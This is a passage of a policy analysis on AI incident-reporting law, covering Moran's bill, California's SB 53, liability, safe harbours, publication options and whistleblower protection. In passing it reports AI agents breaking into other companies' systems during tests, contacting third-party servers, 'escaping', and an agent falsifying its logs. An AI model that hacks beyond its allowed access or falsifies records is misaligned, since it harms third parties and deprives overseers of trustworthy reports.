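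Bastians and Herbosch note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European regulators share reported information with their American counterparts. Moran's restriction applies to information submitted under his bill, so an American agency that received the same facts from a European regulator could argue that they came from an independent source.

The bill also protects reports that are filed late. The Commerce Department could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day a report was late, but the report would still be barred as evidence about the incident itself. By contrast, pilots must report to NASA within 10 days to avoid a penalty. Moran's bill also appears to protect only the company that files, so the engineer in the hospital example might leave something out for fear that the report could be used against them personally.

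### The White House's advice on liability

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI laboratories that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

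In November, the task force urged federal agencies to be lenient with companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, by offering them at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports this in its summary of a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The task force also asked for clearer reporting rules with less duplication.

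Accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Newsroom America describes them as companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, such as a bank that an agent has broken into. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says the advice would spare AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) fits Newsroom America's account better, because it lists reporting standards for AI developers and legal relief for critical infrastructure providers as separate topics of the meeting. Leniency is easier to justify for a bank that was attacked than for a developer whose carelessness may have caused the attack.

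A follow-up memo dated 7 December gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) says the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies must still fix the flaws they report. If the memo applied to AI developers, it could cover most of the 2026 test incidents. But federal agencies can only decline to use their own powers. They can't cancel a hospital's right to sue or stop a state attorney general from bringing a case like California's.

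### Whether a safe harbour would shield negligence

The obvious objection to the safe harbours that GovAI wants to pilot is that a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting an incident. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for changes that would make AI companies responsible for what their systems do, and a broad safe harbour would undermine those changes.

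Liability alone may not lead developers to report incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent causes $10 million of damage to a stranger. If the developer reports the incident, it will have to pay the full amount. If it stays silent, there is a one in ten chance that someone will trace the agent back to it, so it would pay $1 million on average.

- A fine for failing to report would have to reach $90 million before silence cost as much as reporting. The developer would then face a one in ten chance of paying $100 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while daily fines under Moran's bill could reach $90 million after 45 days.
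- If the chance of being traced rose to one in two, a fine of $10 million would be enough.
- Full immunity would make reporting free, but the victim would bear the $10 million loss and the developer would have less reason to prevent the next escape.

Better detection therefore achieves much of what a safe harbour is meant to achieve, without taking anything from the victim. GovAI's proposals to make agents easier to trace and to require developers to preserve data would both help with detection.

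A narrower safe harbour could waive a regulator's fine while leaving the victim's claim intact. It could exclude deliberate or reckless conduct and require the developer to report within days, keep its logs and correct the fault. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which would make it harder for a company to get protection by giving a misleading account. Near misses are the best place to start a pilot because nobody has been hurt, so nobody loses a claim to compensation.

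McGregor favours "blameless" reporting, which treats the first occurrence of a failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason for punishment. That argument is weaker when a company has had warnings, as OpenAI had before the attack on Hugging Face. A safe harbour could protect the first report of a failure but not a repeat after the company had time to correct it.

### What the annual summaries will contain

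The first anonymised summary of incidents reviewed by California's Office of Emergency Services is due in 2027. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from releasing.

The summary may contain very little. The state's definition is so narrow that, in the office's view, it did not cover even the Hugging Face break-in. The figures will leave out any reports from the public that the office chooses not to review. If the office reviewed only one incident, even a short description could identify the developer, since there are few frontier developers and journalists follow them closely. The office might therefore publish only the number of incidents. A figure of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no serious incident happened, that developers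 missed one, or that they did not report one.

No official annual figures exist to compare with the 80 and 27 incidents in California's complaint. New York will also produce annual reports, but its reporting duty has not begun yet.

Legislators may learn more than the public. California's emergency office and Attorney General can send individual reports to the legislature. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. For less urgent incidents, the bill sets a 30-day deadline for telling Congress, but it ties that deadline to reports under "paragraph (2)", which is about supplemental reports. Read literally, the Secretary would not have to tell Congress about such an incident until the developer sent an update. The bill does not require a public summary.

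### Four ways to publish

Governments could publish full reports, publish anonymised summaries, release reports after a delay, or show them only to approved researchers. People would have learned different things about the Hugging Face break-in under each option.

| Approach | Who gains most | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication at once | Possible victims, other developers, journalists and plaintiffs | Some candour, and the secrecy of unrepaired flaws |
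| Anonymised summaries | Legislators, and developers that want to avoid embarrassment | Causes, and the chance to check a company's account |
| Delayed release | Researchers and the public, once the danger has passed | Early warning |
| Access for vetted researchers | Specialists, and agencies with few specialists of their own | Scrutiny by everyone else |

If the full report had been published the day it was made, other organisations would have known to check their systems for OpenAI's agents, and outside experts could have started work immediately. But attackers might also have learned how to exploit JFrog's software before users had installed a fix. OpenAI's early explanation of the agents' motive differed from METR's later finding, so a first report should be marked as provisional.

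An anonymised summary would have avoided those problems, but it might have disclosed only that one developer's agents had entered another company's systems. It would have left out that impossible tasks in the test had contributed to the attack, and that staff had restarted the tests after an earlier alarm. Those details matter most to another developer designing a similar test. Summaries are more useful for showing trends, provided they include the number of tests behind each figure. The FDA's hidden device reports show that officials can hold data that is unavailable to the people who need it.

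Delayed release would preserve more detail. An agency could publish a report once the affected software had been repaired, with a deadline so that a slow repair did not keep it secret indefinitely. The developer might still want to remove trade secrets, but the agency should decide whether each removal is justified, whereas OpenAI made that decision in METR's investigation.

Vetted researchers could study records that are too sensitive to publish, such as transcripts of agents finding software flaws. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. The public would have to trust the researchers' conclusions, so an agency rather than the developer should choose the researchers. They should also be free to publish criticism of the agency and the developer.

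These approaches can be combined. A short public notice, published as soon as it was safe, could name the developer, the date and the kind of system affected. A full report could follow after repairs, and vetted researchers could see the underlying logs. A national database could hold these notices, reports and logs. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed a database in which companies could report incidents and alert the government, and several other research and policy groups have supported the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

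### Reports from employees and the public

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has failed to report an escape. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who raise concerns with the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

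This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who finds that an agent has falsified its logs would probably qualify. A network engineer who notices the same agent contacting a third party's server might not, and a contractor's staff would not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but an incident below SB 53's threshold may not violate SB 53. The Medicare break-in, for example, was serious but probably not a catastrophic risk.

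In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Moran's bill protects whistleblowers. This is a serious omission because both rely on developers to report their own incidents. The FRONTIER Act would make matters worse if its preemption clause displaced SB 53's employee protections along with the state's reporting duty. Under Moran's bill, an employee's evidence could be especially important because a court could treat it as independent of the company's protected report.

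Members of the public can report incidents to California's emergency office through the same mechanism as developers. Their reports are also exempt from public records requests, though they can still publish what they found. But the form includes questions about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The researchers who found thousands of agents' posts on a German wiki could have described the posts, but only OpenAI could have said with certainty whether the incident involved its internal use of a model.
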